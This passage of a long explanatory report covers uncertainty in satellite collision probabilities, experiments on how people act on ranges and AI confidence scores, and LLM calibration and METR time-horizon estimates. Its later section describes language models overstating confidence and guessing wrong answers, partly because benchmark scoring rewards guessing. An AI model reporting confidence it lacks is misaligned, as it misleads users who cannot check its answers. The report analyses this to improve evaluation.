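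Martin therefore asked which statements false confidence affects. When errors are Gaussian, it doesn't affect statements with a straight boundary, such as "the debris will pass more than 100 m above the satellite". Martin proves that it affects a statement that the truth lies outside a convex region (one with no dents or holes) when the truth is on that region's edge. "No collision" is such a statement, and its region is a small circle. Most tracking errors lead away from the circle, so they tend to make the estimated miss distance too large. For a direct hit with an $S$ of 1 km, the estimated miss distance averages 1.25 km.

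The car's braking limit and the drone's wall from earlier sections are straight boundaries, so this effect does not undermine the case for honest intervals there. The effect may also occur outside small danger zones. Martin (2025), in *Possibilistic inferential models*, simulated 1,000 data sets of 25 points and fitted a straight line to each. The true line crossed zero at −3, but a standard Bayesian analysis often gave a high probability to the false statement that the crossing was above −1. Martin suspects that every statement about a nonlinear function of the unknowns is at least mildly affected, but has not proved it.

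### Correct on average, but uninformative

A calibrated collision probability can still be unable to identify a collision. Morris and colleagues show that the standard calculation follows from Bayes' theorem if every relative position in the plane was equally likely before anyone tracked the objects. Suppose true positions really are spread evenly over a circle of 10 km radius. With a combined radius of 10 m, one conjunction in a million is a collision. If $S$ is 1 km, the calculated probabilities correctly average one in a million, but none can exceed 1 in 20,000, so an operator with a threshold of 1 in 10,000 would never act.

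In the second section's terms, these probabilities are calibrated but have almost no discrimination. An insurer can use them to estimate how many collisions to expect, but they don't identify which satellite to move.

Morris and colleagues doubt that even the average is reliable. An analyst may have no reason to favour one miss distance over another, but that doesn't make them all equally frequent. The researchers added up the collision probabilities for the Hubble Space Telescope from 2021 to 2024 and got about 1.2%. Without evidence about how often each miss distance occurs, that total doesn't justify expecting 12 collisions if 1,000 such telescopes flew for those years.

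A threshold can also leave most of the calculated risk in place. Hubble can't manoeuvre, but Morris and colleagues calculated that avoiding every event with a collision probability above 1 in 10,000, judged one day ahead, would have cut its total calculated risk by only 32%. This is because most of the risk came from many events with small probabilities.

### Two ways to act on poor data

Balch and colleagues propose that operators draw an ellipsoid around each object's predicted position and manoeuvre whenever the two ellipsoids overlap or come within the objects' combined radius of each other. This applies the idea behind aviation's guaranteed bounds to orbits. An ellipsoid that extends four standard deviations contains the true position 99.9% of the time. If the operator always follows this rule, collisions can occur in at most 0.227% of conjunctions. The actual rate would be far lower,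 because that limit holds even if every conjunction is heading for a collision.

When the ellipsoids overlap, the method supports neither "collision" nor "no collision", so poor data can't produce confidence in safety. If operators still have several days, Balch and colleagues advise them to gather more data before deciding to manoeuvre. The limit of 0.227% assumes unbiased Gaussian errors and a covariance that doesn't understate them. It would not hold if the covariances were as overconfident as those of the laser filters in the previous section.

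The *maximum-probability* method, which Salvatore Alfano published in 2005, keeps the estimated miss distance and shrinks the covariance until the collision probability peaks. The operator acts on that peak. In the example with a 500 m miss distance, the peak is 1 in 6,800, so the operator would manoeuvre even if $S$ were 10 km. Hejduk and colleagues describe two real events that the ordinary calculation rated as safe. In one, the probability rose from 6 in a billion to a maximum of 5 in a million, still well below the threshold. In the other, it rose from 7 in 10 million to 5 in 10,000, which would call for action.

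Newman, Hejduk and Johnson, in *Operational Implementation of a Pc Uncertainty Construct for Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis*, object that the maximum is no longer a probability, because nobody has estimated the likelihood of the covariance that produces it. They instead compared past predictions with later, more accurate orbits to find out how wrong each object's covariance tends to be. They then recalculated each collision probability 10,000 times with covariances scaled accordingly. This gave a range of collision probabilities and moved a good number of events into or out of the high-risk category. The method corrects for inaccurate covariances, but it can't remove dilution when the covariance is accurate and large.

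The next table compares the methods for a combined radius of 10 m and a threshold of 1 in 10,000. It replaces the two ellipsoids with a simpler test that NASA has used, in which the operator manoeuvres if the 95% region for the relative position touches the collision circle. Each entry gives the estimated miss distance below which the operator would manoeuvre and, in brackets, the share of direct hits that the method would catch.

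| $S$ | Ordinary probability | Maximum probability | 95% region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 450 m (92%) | 450 m (92%) | 500 m (96%) |
| 500 m | 590 m (50%) | 610 m (52%) | 1,230 m (95%) |
| 1 km | never (0%) | 610 m (17%) | 2,460 m (95%) |

Only the region test has a steady detection rate, which it achieves by triggering more manoeuvres as the data get worse. The maximum-probability method amounts to a fixed distance limit once the uncertainty is large, so it still misses most direct hits when $S$ is 1 km.

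### NASA's reply

Hejduk and colleagues, who work on NASA's conjunction assessments, agree that a low probability in the dilution region is not evidence of safety. In their table of possible decisions, they label such an event "No Conclusion" and a low probability from good data "Safe". But they recommend against manoeuvring in either case. They think the operator should assume by default that the objects will miss, and manoeuvre only when there is positive evidence of danger.

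Hejduk and colleagues argue against large manoeuvres to avoid tracked objects whose positions are very uncertain, partly because manoeuvres carry risks. A thruster can stick, other parts can fail, and a scientific satellite loses data until it returns to its normal orbit. They also point out that Earth orbit contains about 500,000 pieces of debris of 1 cm or more, large enough to end most missions, while the catalogue of tracked objects had about 22,000 entries. Operators therefore already accept the risk from about 95% of potential collisions because they can't do anything about them. Hejduk and colleagues think it inconsistent to demand large manoeuvres for tracked objects whose positions are almost as uncertain as those of untracked debris.

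They applied the same reasoning to the Space Fence, a US military radar that was about to start tracking objects as small as 5 cm. It would reveal many new conjunctions with large uncertainties, but the danger to each satellite would be the same as before.

The argument from untracked debris is weak by itself, because unavoidable dangers don't justify ignoring avoidable ones. The better argument is that a manoeuvre can achieve very little. With an $S$ of 1 km and a combined radius of 10 m, even a predicted direct hit has only a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening. If that figure is calibrated, operators would have to move satellites 20,000 times to prevent one collision, which is worthwhile only if a collision is more than 20,000 times as bad as a manoeuvre.

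Each of those manoeuvres would also be large. NASA advises operators to reduce the probability to about a thirtieth of the threshold. To reduce the probability of a predicted direct hit thirtyfold, the operator has to separate the predicted positions by about 2.6 times $S$. That is 260 m if $S$ is 100 m, but 2.6 km if $S$ is 1 km.

Hejduk and Snow (2024), in *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric*, add that some orbit data are too unreliable to plan with. An operator who assumed a collision in those cases would have to manoeuvre without knowing whether the new path was safer.

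### How many manoeuvres each method would require

Hejduk and colleagues tested the methods on about 11,000 events from 2017 and 2018, involving twelve NASA spacecraft at altitudes of around 700 km. Most events had a probability of practically zero by any method, so they compared the methods mainly on events in the dilution region. Operators usually have to decide about two days before the closest approach.

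| Days before closest approach | Probability above 1 in 10,000 | Maximum probability above 1 in 10,000 | 95% region touches the collision circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59 | 111 | 378 |
| 2 | 48 | 95 | 364 |
| 1 | 33 | 75 | 335 |

Two days ahead, the maximum-probability method would have doubled the number of events that called for action, and the region test would have multiplied it by 7.6. Changing the region's confidence level to 90% or 99% made little difference. If events outside the dilution region are included, the maximum-probability method would have multiplied the total by about 1.6. Hejduk and colleagues thought operators might cope with that increase in 2019, but not after the Space Fence had enlarged the catalogue three- to tenfold.

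Hejduk and Snow repeated the comparison with data from October 2018 to December 2023, for twelve spacecraft in higher orbits and sixteen in lower ones, where atmospheric drag makes positions harder to predict. They counted events per spacecraft per year, and the counts used here are those made two days ahead.

| Lowest altitude of the orbit | Probability above 1 in 10,000 | Only the maximum probability above 1 in 10,000 | Three-sigma region touches the collision circle |
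|---|---|---|---|
| 600–800 km | 1.7 | 1.4 | 84 |
| 350–500 km | 7.7 | 3.2 | 242 |

An operator who followed the region test would have to act every four days in the higher orbits and about two days in three in the lower ones. That is too often for the test to serve as a general instruction to manoeuvre, even though it catches far more direct hits. The case against the maximum-probability method is much weaker than it seemed in 2019. Hejduk and Snow say the extra events in higher orbits would not cause major disruption, and that operators could probably handle those in lower orbits too.

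These counts measure only the burden each method puts on operators. Operators can't count missed collisions, because collisions almost never happen. Hejduk and Snow therefore recommend a calculation based on the chance of detecting a direct hit. If a satellite has a lifetime collision risk of 4 in 10,000 and its operator's method detects 90% of direct hits, the remaining risk is 4 in 100,000. Anyone who proposes a new method could use this calculation to show how much risk each extra manoeuvre removes.

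### A different number from the same data

In *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020) agree that the standard calculation misleads, but recommend correcting it with a *confidence distribution*. This looks like an ordinary probability distribution but is built so that its intervals have the stated coverage. They calculate it directly for the miss distance, instead of calculating a distribution for the position and adding up the part inside the circle. The confidence that the distance is at most $R$ is the probability that a true distance of $R$ would give an estimate at least as large as the one observed.

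One simulation used 100,000 data sets at each of several noise levels, with a combined radius of 2 and a true distance of 1.99, so the satellites only just collide. As the noise grew, the standard method gave more and more confidence in a miss. The confidence distribution wrongly gave more than 95% confidence in a miss in only 5% of the data sets at every noise level. In one case with an estimated distance of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.5, the confidence distribution gave 22% confidence in a collision, while the standard method gave slightly less than 5%.

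When $S$ is much larger than $R$, the confidence in a collision is close to $\exp(-D^2/2S^2)$. This is the collision probability without the factor $R^2/2S^2$ that causes the dilution. For an estimated miss distance of 500 m, the confidence is 4% if $S$ is 200 m and 88% if $S$ is 1 km.

The 88% means that a direct hit would produce an estimate of 500 m or more 88% of the time, so the estimate is hardly any evidence against one. It does not mean that the satellites will probably collide. The confidence distribution also places this 88% on a distance of exactly zero, which is strange as a statement of belief. Balch and his co-authors objected that such a distribution sometimes can't provide a two-sided interval and can still suffer from false confidence. Lee and Lee (2023), in *Point Mass in the Confidence Distribution*, reply that the coverage is correct because of the concentration at zero,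 and that the false confidence theorem does not apply to a distribution of this kind.

Lee and Lee also criticize methods designed to avoid false confidence in every possible statement, because they can withhold belief from true statements too. The ellipsoid method, for example, can never give positive support to a collision while the ellipsoids are larger than the satellites. That is acceptable for checking whether a collision is still possible. But it gives an operator with forty overlapping pairs no way to decide which to deal with first, whereas the ordinary collision probability at least ranks them.

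### What operators do now and what they need to know

In the August edition of its collision avoidance handbook, NASA (2026) still recommends using collision probability as the main measure and manoeuvring when it exceeds 1 in 10,000. Cautious missions can choose 1 in 100,000. The handbook names the methods of Alfano and of Balch and colleagues as more conservative options, which operators may use if their risk tolerance calls for it. *Space systems*, an international technical report on avoiding collisions in orbit, likewise covers keep-out zones, collision probability and maximum probability.

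The handbook also recommends a manoeuvre if the estimated miss distance is less than the combined radius, whatever the probability. This rule can apply when dilution keeps the probability below the threshold, but it rarely will. With an $S$ of 1 km and a combined radius of 10 m, only one direct hit in 20,000 would produce an estimated miss distance below 10 m.

NASA's lower threshold gives better protection. According to NASA's conjunction assessment team, events with a collision probability above 1 in 10 million merit attention. Analysts may then examine the other object's orbit calculation and ask for more tracking, according to Newman and colleagues. In the same example, 99.8% of direct hits would exceed this threshold, so the team would at least monitor almost all of them. The handbook also advises operators to check that the data are good enough to act on. For instance, they usually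 shouldn't rely on an orbit predicted further ahead than the length of time its observations cover.

More tracking is the right response to a diluted probability because it costs much less than a manoeuvre and can settle the question. But tracking time is limited, and the probability doesn't show where more tracking would help most. For the conjunction with an estimated miss distance of 500 m, the probability is 1 in 18,000 if $S$ is 200 m and 1 in 23,000 if $S$ is 1 km. An operator who saw only these figures would treat the two cases alike. If $S$ is 200 m, a direct hit would produce an estimate of 500 m or more only 4% of the time, so the operator has fairly good evidence that the objects will miss each other. If $S$ is 1 km, a direct hit would produce such an estimate 88% of the time, so the operator knows almost nothing about whether they will collide.

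A warning should therefore give a second number beside the probability, such as this percentage or the maximum probability, to show whether the risk looks low because the objects are far apart or because their positions are uncertain. The standard conjunction message already contains both objects' predicted positions and covariances, so software could calculate either number without new measurements.

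## Do people decide better when they are given intervals?

Reporting the uncertainty in a collision probability helps only if the analyst who reads it acts on it. A car's planner uses an interval's width as its programmers chose, but a person can ignore the width, misread it, or trust the source less for admitting to it. Experiments on people therefore measure three outcomes: trust in the number and its source, understanding of how uncertain the number is, and the quality of decisions. These don't always improve together. For example, an official might dislike a range and still choose better after seeing it.

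### The preference for narrow intervals

Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, asked people in three studies to rank different estimates of the same quantity. *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997) describes one of the questions, which was how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987. Participants saw the estimates "140–150" and "50–300" and learned that the correct answer was 159. 90% of them said the first estimate was better, although only the second contains the answer. Yaniv and Foster's explanation is that people trade accuracy against informativeness, judging an error by its size relative to the interval's width and valuing narrow intervals because they are more informative.

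The participants' choice was reasonable, so it is weaker evidence for narrow, overconfident reports than it looks. The midpoints of the two ranges, 145 and 175, miss the truth by 14 and 16, so the narrow range is slightly better for someone who needs one number. The ranking by the interval score from the second section, where lower is better, depends on the confidence claimed. The narrow range scores 370 and the wide one 250 if they are 95% intervals, but 46 and 250 if they are 50% intervals. The wide range scores better only if the claimed confidence is above 92.5%, and neither estimate came with a confidence level. The participants also already knew the answer, so they had no decision to make.

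People who produce intervals also make them too narrow. Yaniv and Foster (1997) asked 131 people 42 general-knowledge questions in three formats. One group had to give 95% intervals, but these included the truth only 43% of the time and would have had to be about 17 times as wide to reach 95%. They were not significantly wider than the intervals of a group that gave a best guess and a "plus-or-minus error". Most people therefore seem to use an interval to show the rough size of their error, whatever confidence level the question specifies.

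Yaniv and Foster suggest that this happens partly because a listener can see at once that an estimate is narrow but finds out only later whether it was right. If so, overconfident advisers should lose their advantage when listeners regularly learn the outcome.

### What a range does to trust

Many officials expect a range to damage their credibility, as Manski found at the Congressional Budget Office. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020). In one text, an official report put the number of unemployed people in the UK at 1,484,000. Some readers saw only that number, while others also saw a range from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000 or a sentence saying that the number could be somewhat higher or lower. The table gives the average effects across the four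 experiments, in standard deviations, compared with showing the number alone.

| | Numerical range | Verbal statement |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived uncertainty | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

The range made readers see the number as less certain but barely lowered their trust in the source. The vague sentence lowered trust more and gave less information. Readers' attitudes to immigration affected how much they trusted migration figures, but not how they reacted to a range. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern for COVID-19 statistics in a later survey experiment with 10,519 people. Reporting uncertainty may have slightly lowered trust in the number, but it did not change trust in the source.

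Van der Bles and colleagues point out that readers who had not realized a figure was uncertain should rely on it less once they know. The averages hide some disagreement. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, between 25 and 49% of participants in a series of studies took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8 and 20% took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

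Ratings of trust don't show whether people will act on an estimate. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice...*, measured this in 12 experiments with 17,615 people in the United States. In a typical experiment, participants predicted the total points in an American football game and then saw a statistical model's prediction, such as 45 points. Some also read that the model gave a 75% chance that the total would be between 30 and 60. Participants then chose whether to submit their own prediction or the model's, and earned money if the one they submitted was close.

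In 11 of the 12 experiments, people followed the advice more when it came with an interval, and the difference was statistically significant in seven. The effect was small, about 3 percentage points. It was usually in a helpful direction, because most participants still preferred their own predictions even though the model was more accurate whenever the researchers intended its advice to be good. But in an experiment that compared good advice with random advice, adding an interval made people follow both more, by about the same amount.

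### Whether people notice the width

Readers can notice that a number is uncertain without understanding how uncertain it is. In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues gave some readers a range half as wide as the original and others one twice as wide. The width had no significant effect on how uncertain readers thought the number was, probably because they had no way to tell whether 70,000 people either way was a lot.

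In Gaertig and Simmons's last experiment, 1,959 people guessed how 100 others had answered survey questions. They chose a human adviser's guess over their own 34.8% of the time when it came alone, 40.6% with a 75% interval and 40.8% with a 95% interval. Both kinds of interval were overconfident, since each contained the truth only about 60% of the time. The researchers had set the adviser's guess at the true answer, 5 away from it or 11 away, in a ratio of 1 to 2 to 2, while the 75% intervals extended 5 or 6 either side of the guess and the 95% intervals 7 to 10. Participants received no feedback, so they couldn't have discovered the overconfidence, and the intervals made them rate the adviser as more accurate.

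People did use the intervals in one sensible way, as a check on their own guesses. Among those whose guess lay outside the 95% interval, seeing the interval raised the share who took the advice from 36% to 46%. Among those whose guess lay inside, the share fell from 32% to 28%, which could be chance. This check works only if the interval is honest, because an overconfident interval is too narrow and will lead some people to abandon plausible guesses that fall outside it.

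Words such as "estimated" and "around", which journalists and statisticians often use instead of a range, convey almost no uncertainty. When van der Bles and colleagues added only one of these words to a figure, readers thought it no less certain. They also ran a test on the BBC News website, with 1,531 readers, using an article that reported a rise in unemployment from 3.8 to 3.9%. One version gave a range of 3.7 to 4.1%, which includes the earlier figure, so unemployment may not have risen at all. Readers of that version rated the number a quarter of a point more uncertain on average and trusted it about as much. The researchers didn't ask whether readers still believed that unemployment had risen, which would have tested their understanding better.

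### Salting roads

The best evidence on decisions comes from experiments in which people repeatedly act on forecasts and see the outcomes. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, describes several from the psychologist Susan Joslyn's laboratory at the University of Washington. In one, 304 people, mostly students, each managed a company that had to keep a town's roads free of ice for 120 simulated days. Salting the roads cost 1,000 dollars. Not salting them cost nothing if the night stayed above freezing and 6,000 dollars if it didn't. The best policy was therefore to salt whenever the chance of frost was above one in six.

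Everyone saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature. Some saw only that, while others also saw either the chance of frost or a recommendation from a computer that applied the best policy. On half of the days, the forecasts were twice as inaccurate as on the other half. The forecast temperatures were the same in both halves, so people who saw only the temperature couldn't tell the difference in advance. But the average chance of frost was 25% in one half and 36% in the other.

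LeClerc scored each decision by its expected cost, so that luck with the weather didn't count. The order of the two halves affected the results, so the main comparison uses only the 150 or so people who started with the more accurate forecasts.

| Information with the temperature | Daily loss compared with the best policy (dollars) | Trust in the forecast (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 330 | 2.1 |
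| Recommendation | 293 | 2.2 |
| "20% chance" | 223 | 2.6 |
| "20 out of 100 days like this" | 205 | 2.8 |

Stating the chance of frost cut the avoidable loss by a third or more, and trust was also higher. The recommendation did not help significantly, although anyone who always followed it would have had no avoidable loss. This result counts against giving people only a conclusion, at least when they don't know how the system reached it. These participants knew that the computer considered costs and uncertainty, but not which rule it used.

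Even the best group decided badly. Someone who ignored the forecasts and salted every day would have lost only 38 dollars a day compared with the best policy. People who saw the percentage rarely salted without need, but on days when salting was the better choice, they left the roads unsalted even more often than the temperature-only group. They probably did better overall because they took these risks on days when frost was less likely.

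The payment scheme may have encouraged gambling. Participants received one real dollar for every 1,000 simulated dollars above 24,000 they had left at the end. Someone who salted every day would have finished with exactly 24,000 and received nothing, the same as a gambler who lost heavily.

The experiment also tested reporting the probability of 32°F or less, which is easier to use than an interval. If the forecast is 35°F and that probability is 20%, the matching 95% interval is about 28 to 42°F, assuming Gaussian errors. A road manager who saw only the interval would know that frost was possible, but would have to work out the 20% to compare it with one in six. When a forecaster knows which threshold matters to the recipient, the chance of crossing it is probably more useful to report than an interval.

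### Confidence scores from AI systems

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) studied how an AI's stated confidence in its answers affects the people who read them. They gave 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer with high, medium or low stated confidence, and could change their own. The AI was right on half the puzzles, while people in a pilot study had been right on about a quarter.

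On eight puzzles, the AI stated high confidence when it was right and low confidence when it was wrong, and its advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points. On seven others the pattern was reversed, and accuracy rose by only 2 points. The gain was smaller mostly because of correct answers given with low confidence. Participants who had started with a wrong answer usually rejected these, but they usually accepted correct answers given with high confidence.

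Fregosi and colleagues call the matching scores "well-calibrated", but on the eight matching puzzles people could tell from the label whether the answer was right. Calibration alone doesn't allow that. When a calibrated system reports 90% confidence, it is still wrong one time in ten, and nobody can tell which time. The 20 points therefore show the most that people could gain from a system whose scores perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones, and a real system with honest scores would help less. Every participant also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so some of the gap could come from differences between the puzzles.

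Across the whole session, each participant got advice from one AI whose high and low confidence labels matched whether its answers were right 8 times out of 15, hardly better than chance. The participants kept responding to the labels and rated confident advice as more useful. Someone who knew how unreliable the labels were would have ignored them, but the participants had little chance to find out because they never learned the correct answers.

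Fregosi and colleagues also discuss an experiment by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, who reported in 2022 that people can sometimes be more accurate with an AI that overstates its confidence, because people interpret probabilities imperfectly. If users treat a stated 80% as 65%, for example, a system that means 80% could bring them closer to the right belief by reporting 95%. The overconfident estimator B in the second section was similarly useful to a recipient who knew the correction factor, although here the designer applies the correction for the user. But as with B, a user who takes the reported confidence literally will rely on the system too much.

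### What people could gain from a prediction set

An AI system can report a prediction set, such as "benign mole or melanoma", instead of a confidence score. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) show how to measure how much such a report could help. They imagine an ideal user who knows how often each outcome follows each possible report and always chooses the action with the lowest expected loss. The value of the report is how much it lowers this user's expected loss.

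Suppose a doctor uses photographs of moles to decide which patients to refer to a specialist. A referral has a loss of 5 and a missed cancer a loss of 100, so the doctor should refer anyone whose chance of cancer is above 5%. A calibrated model gives 10% of patients a 30% chance of cancer, another 20% a 4% chance, and the rest no chance. A second version reports only a set of possible diagnoses, which includes cancer if its probability is above 3%.

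| User and report | Patients referred | Expected loss per patient |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal user, no report | none | 3.8 |
| Ideal user, probabilities | 10% | 1.3 |
| Ideal user, sets | 30% | 1.5 |
| Doctor who acts on the likeliest diagnosis, probabilities | none | 3.8 |
| Doctor who refers whenever the set includes cancer | 30% | 1.5 |

For the ideal user, the probabilities are worth 2.5 and the sets 2.3, because the sets don't distinguish a 4% chance from a 30% chance. But a real doctor who always acts on the most likely diagnosis gains nothing from the probabilities, because "benign" is the most likely diagnosis for every patient. For that doctor, a set that includes cancer might lead to better decisions, even though it contains less information.

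Nobody can say in general how much a set will help, because it doesn't show which of its answers are more likely. Hullman and colleagues describe several ways people might use one, such as forming their own opinion first and checking whether it is in the set, or considering only the listed answers. A set can do harm if someone treats all its answers as equally likely. When the model gives one answer a 90% chance and another 8%, a person who picks between them at random is right 49% of the time, compared with 90% for someone who accepts the model's best single answer.

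Trials have found both benefits and unexpected behaviour. In a trial by Straitouri and Rodriguez, cited by Hullman and colleagues, people labelled images more accurately when they had to choose from the prediction set. This rule prevents the worst guesses, but it also prevents an expert from overruling a set that omits the correct label. In another trial, by Zhang and colleagues, people could use the sets more freely, and some used them to check their own labels while others used them to decide what to look for in the image. Some also seem to have favoured labels that were not in the set but were similar to ones that were. Clinicians interviewed by Lu and colleagues said they would use sets mainly to rule dangerous conditions in or out, which is close to the cautious rule in the last row of the table.

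An expert may also know something that the model doesn't. Suppose the model gives a patient a 4% chance of cancer, and the patient mentions that the mole has recently changed shape. The 4% is correct on average for all patients with similar photographs, but the chance could be far higher for those whose moles have changed. A doctor who defers to the calibrated number would make a mistake that a less trusting doctor would avoid. Hullman and colleagues note that organisations often keep a person in charge of the decision because that person may have extra information. If the person has none, letting the model decide should give better results on average.

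### An experiment that would answer the question

These results suggest that officials have little reason to fear numerical ranges, and that people decide better when they know the chance of the event that matters to them. The results don't show that an honest interval leads to better decisions than an overconfident one, because most of the experiments compared some statement of uncertainty with none. Fregosi and colleagues did vary whether the stated confidence was justified, but they gave participants no feedback.

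The road-salting task could provide the missing comparison. Everyone would see the same forecast temperature. One group would also see an honest 95% interval, a second would see an interval a quarter as wide but also labeled 95%, and a third would see only the temperature. When the forecast is 35°F and the honest interval is 28 to 42°F, the narrow one is 33 to 37°F and seems to rule out frost. A manager who believes it will leave the roads unsalted, at an expected cost of 1,200 dollars instead of 1,000 for salting. A fourth group would see equally overconfident intervals around a more accurate forecast, to test whether the greater accuracy makes up for intervals that are too narrow.

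Participants should start with real money they can lose. The researchers should score decisions by expected cost, as LeClerc did, because Hullman and colleagues point out that a good decision can have a bad outcome. To measure understanding, they should also ask participants to estimate the chance of frost. Halfway through, they should let participants choose which forecaster to keep, which would show whether people still prefer narrow intervals after some experience. If results vary as much between people as they did in LeClerc's groups, about 130 people per group would be enough to reliably detect a difference of 50 dollars a day.

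The answer will probably depend on how often participants see the overconfident forecaster fail. If there is a 20% chance of frost on days when the narrow interval seems to rule it out, about nine in ten participants would see at least one frost within ten such days. If the harmful event happened once in 1,000 days, about nine in ten would finish all 120 days without seeing it. They could earn more with the overconfident forecaster and trust it more, even if its advice would cost them more in the long run. The researchers should therefore test both common and rare events, since satellite operators and pilots almost never see the outcome that their intervals are meant to help them avoid.

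## Uncertainty about AI models: their stated confidence and their test results

People who use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often can't check the answers they get, so they depend on the model to show how likely an answer is to be wrong. Similarly, developers and officials depend on evaluators' estimates of what a model can do when they decide what safeguards it needs.

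### How to check a model's stated confidence

An engineer can ask a model many questions with known answers and have it give a percentage with each reply. The engineer then groups the replies by percentage and compares each group's average stated confidence with its share of correct answers. The usual summary is the *expected calibration error*, the average gap weighted by group size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\big|,$$

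where group $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $n$ answers. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in 100 answers, of which 70 are right, and 60% in another 100, of which 55 are right. The gaps are 20 and 5 percentage points, so the calibration error is 12.5 points. Engineers should use a proper scoring rule as well, because a model that gives every answer its average accuracy has a calibration error of zero.

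Users are most likely to act on an answer without checking it when the model's stated confidence is very high, which is also when that confidence is hardest to test. If a model's stated confidence is 99.9% but only 99% of its answers are right, it makes ten times as many errors as the stated figure implies. Yet a test of 100 such answers would find no errors 37% of the time.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) concludes that language models systematically overestimate their chance of being right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. In May 2025, they asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

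If a model answers the same question with three different dates, at most one can be right, so repeating a question can reveal misplaced confidence without an answer key. But a model that gives the same wrong date every time would pass. Comparing two laser filters that track the same vehicle works the same way and has the same weakness, since both filters can agree on a wrong estimate.

DeepSeek-V3 is now far behind the best models, and a few examples can't show how common such errors are. The paper's explanation of why models guess is more useful.

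### Why models guess

A model first learns to imitate a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Kalai and colleagues prove that this leads to false statements even if the text contains none. They compare writing true statements with the easier task of recognizing them, in a test where half of the statements are true and half are random errors. The share of false statements the model writes is at least

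$$2 \times (\text{share it misclassifies}) - \frac{\text{number of possible true statements}}{\text{number of possible false ones}} - \delta,$$

where $\delta$ measures miscalibration and should be small after pretraining.

Suppose the model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of 365 dates the same probability. Because no date stands out, the model rejects them all in the recognition test and gets the true half of the examples wrong. The formula then gives an error rate of at least $1 - 1/364$, or 99.7%. A random guess would be wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7%.

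The model's probabilities are well calibrated in this example, but the user sees only a point estimate, a single date drawn from them, with no indication of its uncertainty.

Later training could teach the model to reply "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests discourage this, because they give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess can then only help. If a wrong answer instead costs $c$ points, answering with a probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of

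$$p - c\,(1-p),$$

which is positive only if $p$ is above $c/(1+c)$. This has the same form as the newsvendor's critical quantile.

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Each answers 60 correctly with full confidence and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. Model A leaves those 40 blank, while model B guesses.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Break-even confidence | Score of A | Expected score of B |
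|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60 | 70 |
| 1/3 | 25% | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 50% | 60 | 40 |
| 3 | 75% | 60 | −20 |
| 9 | 90% | 60 | −200 |

Model B ranks above model A when wrong answers carry no penalty, even though B gives 30 wrong answers and A gives none. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change the scoring of the main tests. They think adding a few specialized tests for false statements would achieve little while the tests that developers compete on still reward guessing.

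A penalty for wrong answers also lowers an overconfident model's score. If the penalty is 3 points and a model is 90% confident in answers that are right only 70% of the time, it will answer and lose an average of 0.2 points per question. But the test has to state the penalty in advance, because whether the model should answer depends on it. The score shows only whether the model's confidence was above the break-even point, so a user with a different break-even point still needs the model's stated confidence.

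Developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers, which can reward overconfidence as test scores do. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* notes that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Neither paper's argument shows how much of a current model's overconfidence comes from each cause.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Evaluators have to estimate a model's abilities from a limited number of tasks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports a *time horizon*, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Task length is how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and that a program can check the results.

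The method, which METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes in detail, has four steps.

1. METR pays skilled people to do the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates its length.
2. The model attempts each of about 230 tasks several times, and each attempt passes or fails.
3. A computer fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as the task length $t$ grows:

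$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

4. The fitted value of $h$ is the 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls.

METR calculates the interval by *bootstrapping*, which means repeating the analysis on random selections from the same data. The tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks. For each selection, METR draws families at random, so that some appear twice and others not at all, then draws tasks within each family and attempts at each task in the same way. It fits the curve again to each selection, and the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval.

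Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

A model's chance of success can vary among tasks of the same length, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every 12-hour task. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

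### Why the interval is so wide

The curve for Opus 4.6 falls slowly, from about an 81% chance of success on one-hour tasks to 50% on 12-hour tasks and 40% on 24-hour tasks. So an error of ten percentage points in the measured success rate on long tasks can change the 50% horizon by a factor of two.

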